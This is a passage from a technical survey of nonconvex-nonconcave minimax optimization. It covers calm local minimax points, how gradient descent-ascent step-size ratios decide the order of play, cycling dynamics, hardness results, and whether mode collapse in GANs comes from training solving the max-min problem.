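*Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023) deals with a different difficulty, illustrated by the payoff −x² + 2xy³ − y⁶. This equals −(x − y³)², so the max player can always bring it back to 0 by choosing the cube root of x. The origin is a local minimax point with h(δ) = δ^(1/3). But y has to move 100 times as far as x when x moves by 0.001, and 10,000 times as far when x moves by 0.000001. At the origin the second derivatives are the same as those of −x², a game in which the max player has no influence and the origin isn't a solution.

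The definition of a calm local minimax point rules this out by requiring h(δ) ≤ κδ for some constant κ, so the response can be at most κ times as long as the move. The payoff's second-order approximation then covers both moves, which gives a necessary condition even when B = 0. For every small move u, there must be a response v with Au² + 2Cuv + Bv² ≥ 0. Such a response exists for −x² + 2xy but not for −(x − y³)², so the origin of the second function correctly fails the test for calm points.

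Requiring calmness often rules out no solutions. Ma and colleagues show that every local minimax point is calm if it lies away from the edges, the payoff is smooth there, and the payoff curves strictly downwards in y. A global solution is also calm if, whenever x moves, some best response moves by at most a fixed multiple of that distance. A form of gradient domination guarantees this.

Calmness also helps in games with constraints or kinks, where ordinary second derivatives aren't enough. In fair classification, for example, the min player trains a classifier and the max player puts weight on the categories where the classifier does badly. In *Calm local optimality for couple-constrained minimax problems*, Ma and Ye (2025) extend the conditions to games where the first move restricts the second. They also find that many earlier results about local minimax points relied on an unstated assumption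 of calmness.

The table applies the definitions to the examples above. The point is the origin except in the last row, where it is (0, π).

| Payoff | Local saddle point | Differential Stackelberg | Calm local minimax | Local minimax | Sequential solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² − y² | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| −x² + 5xy − y² | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| −x² + 2xy | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
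| −(x − y³)² | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| 0.2xy − cos y | no | no | no | no | yes |

### Which kind of solution suits machine learning?

Jin and colleagues argue that the sequential solution is the right one for most applications, because researchers formulate GANs and adversarial training as games in which one player moves first. A saddle point is a solution to the simultaneous game, and it often doesn't exist.

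Gidel and colleagues accept this for adversarial training, where the defender wants protection against attacks designed for the deployed classifier, but not for many other applications. In poker or StarCraft II, players have to commit to a strategy without seeing the opponent's, and a strategy designed to beat one opponent may be easy for others to exploit. Gidel and colleagues therefore want a game to have a single value and a strategy for each player that guarantees it.

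A sequential solution gives only the first mover a guarantee. Its x\* keeps the payoff at or below the min-max value whether or not the opponent sees it, but its y\* may be a poor choice against a different x, as y = 1 is in the game with payoff xy. This is a serious defect for someone training a poker player on the max side. When randomising makes the min-max and max-min values equal, both players have strategies that guarantee the game's value.

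GANs are the harder case because, as Gidel and colleagues point out, the two networks usually take turns with steps of similar size. Neither network finds a best response in a few steps, so the discriminator isn't really a second mover during training. They therefore expect training to reach a locally stable point. Their limited-capacity theorem shows that some games between large networks have approximate equilibria.

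That is a good argument about what training can reach, but we still have to decide which generator we want. Users of a GAN normally keep the generator and discard the discriminator, so the discriminator's guarantee is of little use to them. Sidheekh and colleagues show that, with the best discriminator, F(x) measures the distance between the real and generated distributions, and that the kind of distance depends on the GAN's payoff. By minimising F, the first mover therefore makes that distance as small as possible.

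The experiments also suggest that a generator can be good without a saddle point. Fiez and colleagues found that GAN training can settle at points that are differential Stackelberg equilibria but not local saddle points, and that both networks perform well there. Another example is the GAN that produced realistic images until its generator trained alone. Both results are consistent with the limited-capacity theorem, which guarantees only that much smaller networks can't gain against a large one. In that GAN, the generator that gained by training alone was the same size as before.

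## Which of the two problems does gradient training solve, and can another method do better?

Researchers usually train both players with gradient descent-ascent (GDA). At every step the min player moves x a little way down the slope of f, and the max player moves y a little way up it:

x ← x − (η/γ)·∂f/∂x

y ← y + η·∂f/∂y

Here η is the step size, and the step-size ratio γ is how many times faster the max player moves than the min player.

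If γ = 1, this rule gives the same updates for the min-max and max-min problems. The max-min problem is equivalent to minimising over y the maximum over x of −f, so the players swap roles and the payoff changes sign. GDA on this problem moves y down the slope of −f, which is up the slope of f, and moves x up the slope of −f, which is down the slope of f. These are the original updates, so equal step sizes give no way to choose one problem over the other. Letting the players take turns hardly changes this, because with very small steps simultaneous and alternating updates follow the same path.

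### A faster player becomes the second mover

The payoff −x² + 5xy − y² has a solution at the origin if the min player goes first and no solution if the max player does. With very small steps, GDA on this payoff follows the flow

dx/dt = (2x − 5y)/γ,  dy/dt = 5x − 2y.

The coefficients form a matrix, the Jacobian, with rows (2/γ, −5/γ) and (5, −2). In two variables, the origin attracts nearby paths if the trace of this matrix (the sum of its diagonal) is negative and its determinant is positive. The determinant, 21/γ, is always positive, and the trace, 2/γ − 2, is negative only if γ is above 1.

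So the players spiral into the origin if the max player is faster and away from it if the min player is faster. If they are equally fast (γ = 1), they move around the origin on an ellipse where 5x² − 4xy + 5y² is constant. This holds for infinitely small steps, and steps of finite size push the players outwards. At γ = 1 each step multiplies 5x² − 4xy + 5y² by 1 + 21η², so GDA slowly diverges. At γ = 2 it converges if η is below 2/21, or about 0.095.

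Reversing all the signs gives x² − 5xy + y², where the origin is a solution only if the max player goes first. The trace is now 2 − 2/γ, so the origin attracts only when γ is below 1. In these two games, the ratio of step sizes determines which of the two problems GDA solves.

A large γ restores the order because the max player has time to respond. In the original game, y gets close to its best response, 2.5x, before x has changed much. At y = 2.5x, the slope of f in x is −2x + 5(2.5x) = 10.5x. This equals the slope of F(x) = 5.25x², the highest payoff the max player can get against x. The min player therefore moves down F, although its update uses only the slope of f at the current pair.

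Jin and colleagues prove more generally that, as γ grows without bound, every point that passes the strict test for a local minimax point (B < 0 and A − C²/B > 0, in the earlier notation for second derivatives) becomes stable under GDA. Any other point that stays stable is a stationary point where the curvature in y is zero in some direction.

### How much faster?

No single finite ratio γ works for every function. With one variable per player, the Jacobian has trace B − A/γ and determinant (C² − AB)/γ. If A and B are both negative at a strict local minimax point, the point is attracting only when γ is greater than A/B. For −100x² + 30xy − y², γ must be greater than 100.

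Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, show that a sufficiently regular stationary point is stable for every ratio γ above some finite threshold, which depends on the point, if and only if it passes the strict test. If a point fails the test but is stable at some ratio, a large enough finite γ makes it unstable. They also show how to compute both thresholds, but the calculation needs the second derivatives at the point, which aren't available until the point has been found.

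At a fixed ratio, GDA can also settle at a point that solves neither problem. This can't happen at a point with a negative trace and a positive determinant if each player has one variable. Such a point is a local solution for one order or the other, as the signs of A and B show. With two variables each, consider

f = (−x₁² + 5x₁y₁ − 2y₁²) + (2x₂² − 5x₂y₂ + y₂²).

The origin is a solution of the first bracket only if the min player goes first, and of the second bracket only if the max player goes first. Under GDA, the origin is stable in the first pair of variables when γ is above 1/2 and in the second pair when γ is below 2. Training at γ = 1 therefore converges to the origin, which isn't a solution of the whole game in either order. Raising γ above 2 makes the origin unstable.

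For some classes of function, we know how large the ratio has to be. Suppose the slopes of f change at a rate of at most ℓ, and f curves downwards in y at a rate of at least μ. The condition number is κ = ℓ/μ. The threshold A/B above is at most κ, since A is at most ℓ in size and B is at least μ. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, cites a proof that in higher dimensions GDA also needs a ratio of order κ near a solution.

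Convergence from a distant start needs a larger ratio. Ha replaces strong concavity with a weaker condition, gradient domination in y, which requires a steep slope whenever the max player could gain a lot. Under this condition, a ratio of order κ² guarantees that GDA finds a point where F is nearly flat, and with a ratio of smaller order it can fail to find one. If κ is 100, that suggests a ratio of around 10,000, ignoring constants, whereas a common GAN recipe takes five discriminator steps for each generator step.

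### Training that never settles

For the payoff xy, no step-size ratio makes GDA converge. The trace is zero at every γ, and Hu and Simchi-Levi point out that GDA with simultaneous updates is unstable for every pair of constant step sizes. If the min player's step size is a and the max player's is b, each step multiplies bx² + ay² by 1 + ab, so the players spiral outwards.

Changing the update helps here. If the players take turns, they move around a closed curve instead of spiralling out. The extragradient method takes a trial step, measures the slopes there, and uses them to step from the original position. With a common step size s, this multiplies the squared distance to the origin by 1 − s² + s⁴, so the players converge if s is below 1.

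In *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems*, Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2020) found the same three outcomes in a very simple GAN whose generator only shifts random noise. From the same start, GDA diverged, alternating GDA cycled, and extragradient converged. They then penalised large weights for both players. As they increased the penalty, GDA stopped diverging and settled into a cycle, which then shrank to a point. But the penalty changes the game, so that point need not solve the original one.

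A slight change to xy defeats extragradient too. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, study

f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

for small positive ε. With equal speeds, the flow is dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x + ε(y − y³). If r is the distance from the origin, r²/2 changes at the rate ε(y² − y⁴). Averaged around a circle of radius r, this is ε(r²/2 − 3r⁴/8), which is positive on small circles, negative on large ones and zero when r² = 4/3. Paths from both sides therefore approach a cycle of radius about 1.15. The only stationary point is the origin, and it repels.

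Hsieh and colleagues prove that noisy versions of GDA, alternating GDA and extragradient all get trapped by this cycle with high probability if they start near it and use small enough, shrinking steps. With small steps, these methods follow the same flow, so they share its attractors. The exact payoff xy is a misleading example because its circles neither attract nor repel, so small differences between methods determine the outcome.

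The cycle solves neither problem. If the min player goes first, its best move is x = 0, the max player's best responses are y = 1 and y = −1, and the min-max value is ε/4. If the max player goes first, it must choose y = 0, because any other choice lets the min player drive the payoff to −∞. The max-min value is therefore 0.

A faster max player doesn't end the cycling either. The flow is a form of van der Pol's equation, which has an attracting cycle at every γ. When γ is large, y stays near a positive local best response while x slowly falls. Once x is negative, the max player would do better with a negative y, but the slope doesn't lead there. At x ≈ −0.385ε the local peak vanishes, y jumps to the negative side, and x starts to rise. Raising γ does shrink the swings in x, towards 0.385ε on either side of the best first move, compared with about 1.15 at γ = 1.

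Another example from Hsieh and colleagues does have a good stable solution, but an unstable cycle around it prevents paths that start outside the cycle from reaching it. In their tests, adaptive methods such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each variable, failed on both examples, and some tended to converge to solutions of the max-min problem instead of the intended min-max problem. Hsieh and colleagues say it is an open question whether such cycles occur in large-scale training.

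### Adding comparisons to the gradient

GDA cannot find some local minimax points at any step-size ratio γ. For −x² + 2xy, which has zero curvature in y, the trace at the origin is 2/γ, which is always positive, so the origin repels GDA. The origin fails the strict test, so the theorems about large γ do not apply to it.

Hu and Simchi-Levi modify GDA to find points like this one. They add a variable v that slowly follows y, and a term −s(y − v) in the max player's update that pulls y back towards v. This term gives the max player's objective artificial downward curvature. In the example, y quickly settles at v + 2x/s, and the slope in x becomes (4/s − 2)x + 2v. If s is below 2, the min player's objective now curves upwards in x, and the combined system converges to the origin. There v = y, so the added term is zero and the origin is also a solution of the original game.

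After each update, their method tries a random nearby y and adopts it if it raises the payoff by more than a margin that shrinks as the slopes do. This detects false solutions that can't be detected from derivatives. For example, in the earlier variant with y⁴ added to the payoff, one of these comparisons eventually moves the max player away from the origin.

The resulting method converges to any nondegenerate, calm local minimax point if it starts close enough. A local minimax point is calm if the max player's response is at most a fixed multiple of the min player's move. The method also reaches a calm local minimax point with probability 1 from any nonstationary start, provided that at least one exists and every stationary point is nondegenerate. This partly answers the open question of whether any method that uses only payoffs and gradients can converge to local minimax points and nothing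 else.

The global guarantee relies on restarting from random points when an attempt fails. The number of restarts is finite but could be enormous when there are many variables. The guarantee also does not cover the cycling game of Hsieh and colleagues, which has no local minimax point.

### Letting the max player finish

Instead of raising γ, we can use a procedure called a max-oracle to solve the inner problem almost completely before each move of the min player. The min player then tries to minimise F directly, which is the min-max problem by definition.

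This requires the slope of F. It might seem that we would have to work out how the best response changes with x, but Danskin's theorem, from 1967, makes this unnecessary. If the max player's set is compact, the slopes in x are continuous, and x has a single best response y\*, then

∇F(x) = ∇ₓf(x, y\*).

We can treat the best response y\* as fixed when we differentiate. A small change in x moves y\*, but f is flat in y at an interior maximum, so this movement has no first-order effect on the payoff. The theorem also covers maxima at the edge of the set.

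If x has several best responses, F can have a kink at x. Its slope in any direction is then the largest slope that any best response gives in that direction. For (x − y)² on [0, 1], the best responses to x = 1/2 are y = 0 and y = 1, which give slopes of 1 and −1 in x. F therefore rises at rate 1 whether x moves left or right.

The same game shows how much a complete search can matter. Suppose GDA starts with y above x and γ is at least 1. The payoff rises as y moves away from x, so y climbs to 1 and stays there. Then x follows it, and training ends at (1, 1) with a payoff of 0. That looks like a perfect result for the min player, and 0 is indeed the max-min value. But F(1) = 1, so x = 1 is as bad a first move as the game allows. (A little noise can push y below x, and the chase then starts again towards 0.)

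With a max-oracle, a min player at x = 0.3 faces the response y = 1 and moves right. Once x passes 1/2, the response switches to 0 and the min player turns back. It ends up within a step of x = 1/2, the best first move, where the payoff is about 1/4.

The slopes that this min player sees never become small, because F has slope −1 or 1 right up to the kink. We need a different way to measure progress. The usual choice is the Moreau envelope,

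F_λ(x) = min over x′ of [F(x′) + ‖x − x′‖²/(2λ)],

which rounds off the kinks. For F(x) = |x|, the envelope near 0 is x²/(2λ), whose slope x/λ does shrink as x approaches 0. If the slopes of f change at a rate of at most ℓ and λ is below 1/ℓ, the envelope is smooth. If its slope at x is at most ε, then within a distance λε of x there is a point where F is stationary up to an error of ε.

Jin and colleagues use this measure to give a guarantee that needs neither convexity nor concavity. Let the max-oracle come within e of the true maximum each time, and let L bound the steepness of f. Run T + 1 rounds with step size c/√(T + 1) and pick one of the rounds at random. On average, the squared slope of the envelope with λ = 1/(2ℓ) is at most

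2·[F_λ(x₀) − min F + ℓL²c²] / (c√(T + 1)) + 4ℓe.

The first term falls as training goes on. Reaching a slope of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds, each with its own maximisation. More training doesn't reduce the second term, so if ℓ = 1 and the oracle is off by 0.01, the bound on the slope cannot go below 0.2.

This method respects the order of play and cannot cycle forever without progress, as GDA can. It may still stop at a poor local minimum of F, or at any other stationary point. Keeping e small is the harder condition to meet. When the max player is a neural network or an attacker on one, the inner problem is itself non-convex, and a local search is not guaranteed to come within any particular distance of the maximum.

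### What concavity in y buys

If f is concave in y, gradient ascent can find the inner maximum, and the min-max order becomes tractable even when f is non-convex in x. The table shows how many gradient evaluations are necessary and sufficient to reach a slope of ε. It omits constants, logarithms and factors other than ε and κ. When f is concave but not strongly concave in y, ε refers to the slope of the envelope.

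| Problem and method | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Minimisation with no max player | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ |
| Gradient domination in y, GDA | κ²/ε² | κ⁴/ε⁴ |
| Concave in y, best methods | 1/ε³ | 1/ε⁶ |

The middle row comes from Ha, who proved that GDA can't beat these rates if the ratio is fixed and the step sizes never increase. A large ratio makes the min player move slowly and lets noise in the max player's steps affect x. Other methods, such as Smoothed-AGDA, do better. Smoothed-AGDA pulls x towards a slowly moving average of its past positions and needs on the order of κ/ε² exact gradients or κ²/ε⁴ noisy ones, up to logarithmic factors. For κ = 100, that is about 100 times fewer exact gradients than GDA. According to another 2026 result that Ha cites, no method of this type can improve on the κ/ε² rate with exact gradients.

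Methods with the rates in the last row already existed, but until September 2026 the best lower bounds came from easier problems and left open whether faster methods were possible. Wu, Gu and Yang (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, proved lower bounds that match these rates, up to a logarithmic factor for exact gradients. Halving ε therefore takes 8 times as many exact gradients in the worst case, or 64 times as many noisy ones.

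The proof builds a payoff whose variables an algorithm can discover only one at a time. The algorithm starts with every variable at 0 and may move only variables for which it has already found a nonzero slope. Before it can find a slope in the next x variable, it has to work through a whole row of y variables, one gradient at a time. In the noisy version, the algorithm often misses the next slope in the row by chance, so each step along the row takes many attempts. The bound therefore applies to the large class of methods that move only in this way, and not to every possible algorithm.

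### Without concavity, even a weak target is hard

GANs and attacks on neural networks are generally not concave for the max player. Several papers from 2026 show that no fast general method exists for such games, under assumptions that differ from paper to paper. They all use a modest target called an ε-first-order point. In the simplest setting each player has d variables between 0 and 1, and the target is a pair (x, y) with

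−∇ₓf(x, y)·(x′ − x) ≤ ε and ∇ᵧf(x, y)·(y′ − y) ≤ ε

for every allowed x′ and y′. Neither player can then expect to gain more than ε by moving alone, judging only by the slopes. Such a point always exists, because Brouwer's fixed-point theorem applies to a GDA step on this box just as it did for convex Markov games.

These conditions do not depend on the order of play, because the max-min problem leads to the same two inequalities. For example, in the game (x − y)², the point (1/2, 1/2) is a first-order point even though it gives the max player the lowest possible payoff. Every local saddle point and local minimax point satisfies the conditions with ε = 0, so a method that always found one of these would always find a first-order point.

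The same target is easy to reach in ordinary minimisation. If the slope is larger than ε, a gradient step of length proportional to the slope lowers the payoff by at least ε²/(2ℓ). If the payoff starts at 1 and cannot go below 0, there can be at most 2ℓ/ε² such steps. With ℓ = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 20,000 steps, whatever the number of variables. The payoff acts as a potential function, a number that every step improves. In GDA, one player lowers f while the other raises it. If the steps cycle, every quantity returns to its starting value, so no potential function can exist.

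#### PPAD-hardness on a box

Computer scientists describe problems like this with the class PPAD. Its defining problem uses a network of one-way roads, where each junction has at most one road in and one road out. A program tells us the neighbours of any junction we ask about. We know one junction where a path starts, and the task is to find another junction where a path starts or ends. One must exist, because the path we know about has to end somewhere. But if the junctions have N-digit binary labels, there are 2^N of them, and following the path could take us through most of them. PPAD contains every problem that can be translated into this one, and a PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as all of them. Finding a Nash equilibrium between two players whose goals are not opposed is one of the hardest problems in the class. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for it, and most researchers assume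 that none exists, an assumption written as PPAD ≠ P.

Daskalakis and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding first-order points is in PPAD, but they proved it PPAD-hard only when one player's choice restricts the other's, which GANs and adversarial training do not require. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) proves hardness without that condition. For a smooth payoff on the box, given programs that compute the payoff and its gradient, finding an ε-first-order point is PPAD-hard even if 1/ε grows only polynomially with d. If PPAD ≠ P, no algorithm does this in polynomial time.

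Earlier proofs for games where the players' goals are not directly opposed made one player imitate the other. This fails in a zero-sum game because when one player gains by moving closer, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead use a payoff that simulates a logic circuit and encode its values in the distance between the players. A large distance between two groups of variables stands for 1 and a small distance for 0. Each gate changes the incentives of the variables at its output.

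Variables at a gate's output also affect the gates further along, which disturbs those incentives. The construction makes many copies of each variable and adds a different correction to each, so that in some copies the correction nearly cancels the disturbance. A gate can still fail if the players stay together when they should separate, but the payoff is designed so that they can do this only by solving a second PPAD-hard problem. Any first-order point therefore gives a solution to one of the two hard problems.

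#### Exponentially many queries

This argument depends on the unproven assumption that PPAD ≠ P. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) proves a bound without it. In this setting, an algorithm can only query the payoff and slopes at points it chooses, as training does, and has no access to the program for f. Any algorithm that always finds an ε-first-order point must then make exponentially many queries in d, even if 1/ε grows only polynomially. This holds however much the algorithm computes between queries.

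The proof adds to the circuit a gate whose behaviour the algorithm can learn only by querying it. The gate encodes a version of Brouwer's fixed-point problem, for which an exponential lower bound on the number of queries has been known since 1989. Minimisation needs only on the order of 1/ε² queries, and games that are concave in y need a number polynomial in d and 1/ε. General min-max problems are therefore harder than either for every current or future method that works from payoffs and gradients, including GDA and extragradient.

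#### Simple payoffs and few variables

In June 2026, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues showed in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* that first-order points are PPAD-hard to find even when the payoff f is quadratic. The problem remains hard when f has no squared terms and each variable appears in at most three terms. As before, the accuracy is polynomial in d and the assumption is PPAD ≠ P.

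The proof replaces the smooth switches in the circuit with terms whose weights decrease sharply. A heavy term pushes one variable to 0 or 1, and the lighter terms that depend on that variable are too weak to push it back. This gives a polynomial with products of three variables. Extra variables then reproduce the gradients of the cubic terms using only quadratic ones, and copies of variables remove the squares. The query bound can't carry over to this case, because the gradient of a quadratic is linear and 2d + 1 gradients determine the whole function. Computing the answer is still hard, even when f is completely known.

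A sum of products also describes two teams whose members randomise separately. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reached the same conclusion about quadratics independently, and shows that it is PPAD-complete to find an approximate equilibrium between two teams of two. (PPAD-complete means PPAD-hard and in PPAD.)

All these constructions use many variables. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues considered smooth games with one variable per player in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (October 2026). We can easily find a rough answer to such a game by checking every point on a fine grid. The question is whether an algorithm can still be fast when ε has many decimal places. Bisection is when a single player minimises over one variable, since each extra digit takes only three or four more evaluations.

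For two players, the problem is hard for CLS, a class inside PPAD, so no algorithm is polynomial in the number of digits unless every problem in CLS is easy. This is weaker than PPAD-hardness, because CLS might be easy even if PPAD is not. The typical CLS problem is again to find the end of a path, but with a potential that rises at every junction along the way. The proof places such paths in the square and defines a payoff whose slopes vanish only at the ends of the paths. Kalavasis and colleagues also show, without any hardness assumption, that a deterministic algorithm needs on the order of 1/√ε evaluations, so every two extra digits multiply this number by ten.

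These hardness results all concern the worst case. They do not apply to games with gradient domination or to the very wide networks discussed earlier, where GDA provably converges. We also cannot infer from them how often real training problems resemble the hard ones.

### Computing the min-max value itself

Finding a first-order point and finding the min-max value are different problems, so the difficulty of one does not determine the difficulty of the other. The function's value at a first-order point can have almost any relation to the min-max and max-min values, and a sequential solution need not be a first-order point, as the example 0.2xy − cos y showed.

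The value is hard to compute for a simpler reason. Bernasconi and colleagues note in their paper on queries that if f doesn't depend on y, the min-max problem is just minimising a non-convex function over x. Even approximating the lowest value of such a function is intractable in general. Finding a sequential solution would therefore remain NP-hard even if someone found a fast way to reach first-order points.

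A second player makes an upper bound harder to prove. In minimisation, finding an x with a payoff of 0.3 proves that the minimum is at most 0.3. To prove the same bound in a min-max problem, we must also show that no y raises the payoff at that x above 0.3, which requires another global search. Finding a response y shows only that F(x) is at least f(x, y).

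## Does mode collapse in generative adversarial networks come from a reversed order?

Mode collapse is a failure of GAN training in which the generator turns many different random inputs into the same image or a few very similar ones. Goodfellow (2016) reported in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. For example, a generator may keep producing the same dog from different angles. The "modes" are the peaks of the data distribution, such as the different kinds of image in a collection, and a collapsed generator misses most of them.

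Goodfellow suggested that collapse may occur because training solves the max-min problem instead of the min-max problem. In the intended order, the generator moves first and the discriminator responds, so the generator does best by reproducing the data. In the reverse order, the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator is to produce only the image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Simultaneous gradient steps favour neither order, but in Goodfellow's view the result "often behaves like max min".

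The experiments below date from 2016 to 2020 and concern ordinary GANs. Diffusion models have since replaced GANs as the leading image generators. In 2025 and 2026, developers mostly use an adversarial loss as one part of a larger system, for example to sharpen the output of an image or video decoder, or to train a fast generator that imitates a slow diffusion model.

### Both orders give the ideal game the same value

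In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) defined the payoff as

f(p, D) = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated images.

p is the distribution of generated images, and D(x) is again the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real. Suppose the generator can produce any distribution and D can be any function.

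If the generator goes first, the discriminator can choose its best answer for each image separately. An image with probability q(x) in the data and p(x) in the generator's output contributes q log D + p log(1 − D), which is largest at D = q/(q + p). Substituting this gives

F(p) = −log 4 + 2 × JS(q, p),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The min-max value is therefore −log 4, about −1.386, and only a generator that reproduces the data achieves it.

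If the discriminator goes first, the generator can respond to any D by copying the data. The payoff is then the average of log[D(x)(1 − D(x))] over real images, which is at most −log 4 because D(1 − D) is never above 1/4. The discriminator can guarantee this value by choosing D = 1/2 everywhere, so the max-min value is −log 4, the same as the min-max value.

When the discriminator D outputs 1/2 everywhere, the payoff is −log 4 for every generator, including one that produces a single image. Every generator is therefore a best response, much as every x was a best response to y = 0 in the game xy. The reversed order gives the right value but does not require the generator to reproduce the data.

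A slightly wrong discriminator can make collapse the generator's only best response. Suppose the data contain two images, A and B, in equal numbers, and the discriminator gives A a 0.51 probability of being real and B a 0.49 probability. If the generator produces both equally often, the payoff, which it tries to minimize, is −1.387. If it produces only A, the payoff falls to −1.407, so its best response is to collapse completely for a gain of 0.02. Once the discriminator responds to the collapse, the payoff rises to −0.955.

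A difference between the min-max and max-min values can't explain mode collapse in this ideal game. We have to look instead at the limits of real networks, the path training takes, and how a generator responds to an imperfect discriminator.

### A limited generator can create a gap

A Wasserstein GAN shows how a gap can arise. Its payoff is the discriminator's average output on real images minus its average output on generated ones, where the output can change by at most 1 per unit of distance between images. If the discriminator responds optimally, the payoff equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

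Suppose the generator can produce any single image with certainty but cannot reproduce the data. For every discriminator, some image scores at least as high as the average real image. If the generator collapses onto that image, the payoff, which is the average score of real images minus that of generated images, is 0 or below. A constant discriminator guarantees 0, so the max-min value is 0. The min-max value is the smallest distance from the data that the generator can reach, which is positive. The gap between the two values therefore equals this distance. Goodfellow's argument works well here because collapse is the response that keeps the max-min value at 0.

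Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, study a game of this kind. The data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ > 1. The generator outputs wz + u, where z is standard normal noise and |w| ≤ 1, so its output can't spread as widely as the data. Its best first move is w = 1 and u = 0, which leaves it at a distance of (σ − 1)√(2/π) from the data, or about 0.80 when σ = 2. The discriminator's best response is |x|, which rewards distance from the centre. If the discriminator then stayed fixed, the generator could lower the payoff without limit by increasing u. Its output would move away from the data, and collapsing as well would make little difference.

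Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that this game has no saddle point, and neither does the original GAN payoff when D is unrestricted and the noise has as many dimensions as the data. However, a limited generator doesn't always cause a gap. If σ < 1 and the generator is restricted to |w| ≥ 1, its output is too spread out, but w = 1 and u = 0 is part of a saddle point. The discriminator's best response is −|x|, which is highest at the centre, and the generator's output is already as close to the centre as the restriction allows.

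The limits in this example resemble those of practical GANs, whose designers often restrict the generator's weights to stabilise training. A generator restricted this way may not be able to reproduce its training images exactly, so the two orders can have different solutions, though this doesn't determine which one training finds.

### Trained generators were not best responses

In the max-min order the generator moves second, so at a solution it must be a best response to the discriminator. Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiments let us check this. They trained three kinds of GAN on handwritten digits and on photographs of faces, for 200,000 generator steps each, then fixed the discriminator and trained only the generator for another 10,000 steps. In all six cases the payoff fell quickly, so the generator had not been a best response and training had not reached a max-min solution. The images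 also lost their quality completely, which shows how badly a generator can do when it does move second.

They repeated the test with a discriminator that could respond to the generator but was penalized for moving far from its trained state. In the case they describe in most detail, the payoff and the images now changed little. These networks had settled near a proximal equilibrium, so their solution reflected the intended order at least in part.

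Curvature gives similar evidence. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), Berard, Gidel and colleagues trained two kinds of GAN on a mixture of Gaussians, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Training reached stable points where the generator's loss still curved downwards in some directions, yet the generators performed very well. A generator moving second would have followed those directions to a lower loss, but local minimax points allow such curvature. Berard and colleagues compare the discriminator's reaction to the rotation of a saddle, which, if fast enough, keeps a ball in the middle even though gravity pulls it off.

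One of their two GANs is not quite a zero-sum game, because its generator maximises the average of log D on its own images instead of minimising the average of log(1 − D). Goodfellow and colleagues recommended this change in 2014 because it gives stronger gradients early in training. A more important limitation is that both sets of experiments examined only GANs that had trained successfully. A collapsed GAN might still have ended up closer to a max-min solution.

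### Letting the discriminator respond reduces collapse

The reversed-order explanation can hold even if training never reaches a max-min solution. Metz, Poole and colleagues point out in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) that each ordinary generator step treats the discriminator as fixed, and that the best generator against a fixed discriminator produces a single point. Each step is therefore a small move towards collapse. If the discriminator then lowers its rating of that point, the generator moves to another, and this cycle can repeat indefinitely.

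Their remedy is to let the generator anticipate the response. Before each generator step, the method simulates K training steps of the discriminator, from y to y_K, and uses the payoff

f_K(x, y) = f(x, y_K(x, y)).

The gradient of f_K with respect to the generator's weights x has two terms. The first treats y_K as fixed, as in ordinary training. The second measures how the discriminator's reaction to a change in x alters the payoff. With K = 0, the method is ordinary GAN training. As K grows, f_K approaches F, provided the simulated discriminator finds the global maximum.

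Metz and colleagues first tested the method on eight narrow Gaussians arranged in a circle. An ordinary GAN moved from one Gaussian to the next and never covered more than one at a time, while a GAN with K = 10 soon covered all eight. For a harder test, they used images of three handwritten digits, which allow 1,000 possible combinations, and counted how many combinations appeared among 25,600 generated images.

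| Discriminator's size relative to generator | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

These results fit the reversed-order explanation, but the size of the discriminator mattered more than K. Doubling it raised the count from 31 to 628 without any unrolling. Metz and colleagues had to use small networks for this test because networks of reasonable size covered all 1,000 combinations anyway. Unrolling by only one step can also make the results worse. In a test with randomly coloured digits and the smallest networks, K = 1 raised the divergence between the generated and real colours from 0.073 to 0.142, while K = 5 reduced it to 0.049.

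The benefit could come from anticipation or just from having a better discriminator. On the eight Gaussians, training became stable at K = 3 with or without the second term of the slope, which represents anticipation. Metz and colleagues suspected that the discriminator was already close to a best response, where the second term vanishes, so they slowed it down by giving the generator five steps for each discriminator step. Training then needed K = 5 with the second term and K = 10 without it to become stable. Anticipation therefore helps when the discriminator lags behind, but a discriminator that stays close to a best response can stabilize training without it.

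Li, Madry and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics*, compared ordinary training with training against an optimal discriminator, which always gives its best response. The data are an equal mixture of two overlapping normal distributions, and the generator has to find their means. The discriminator chooses two intervals to contain as much of the data and as little of the generator's output as possible. They prove that with an optimal discriminator, the generator gets arbitrarily close to the data from any starting point where its two means differ, given small enough steps. If the means start out equal, the generator has already collapsed, and it can't separate them because both always receive the same update.

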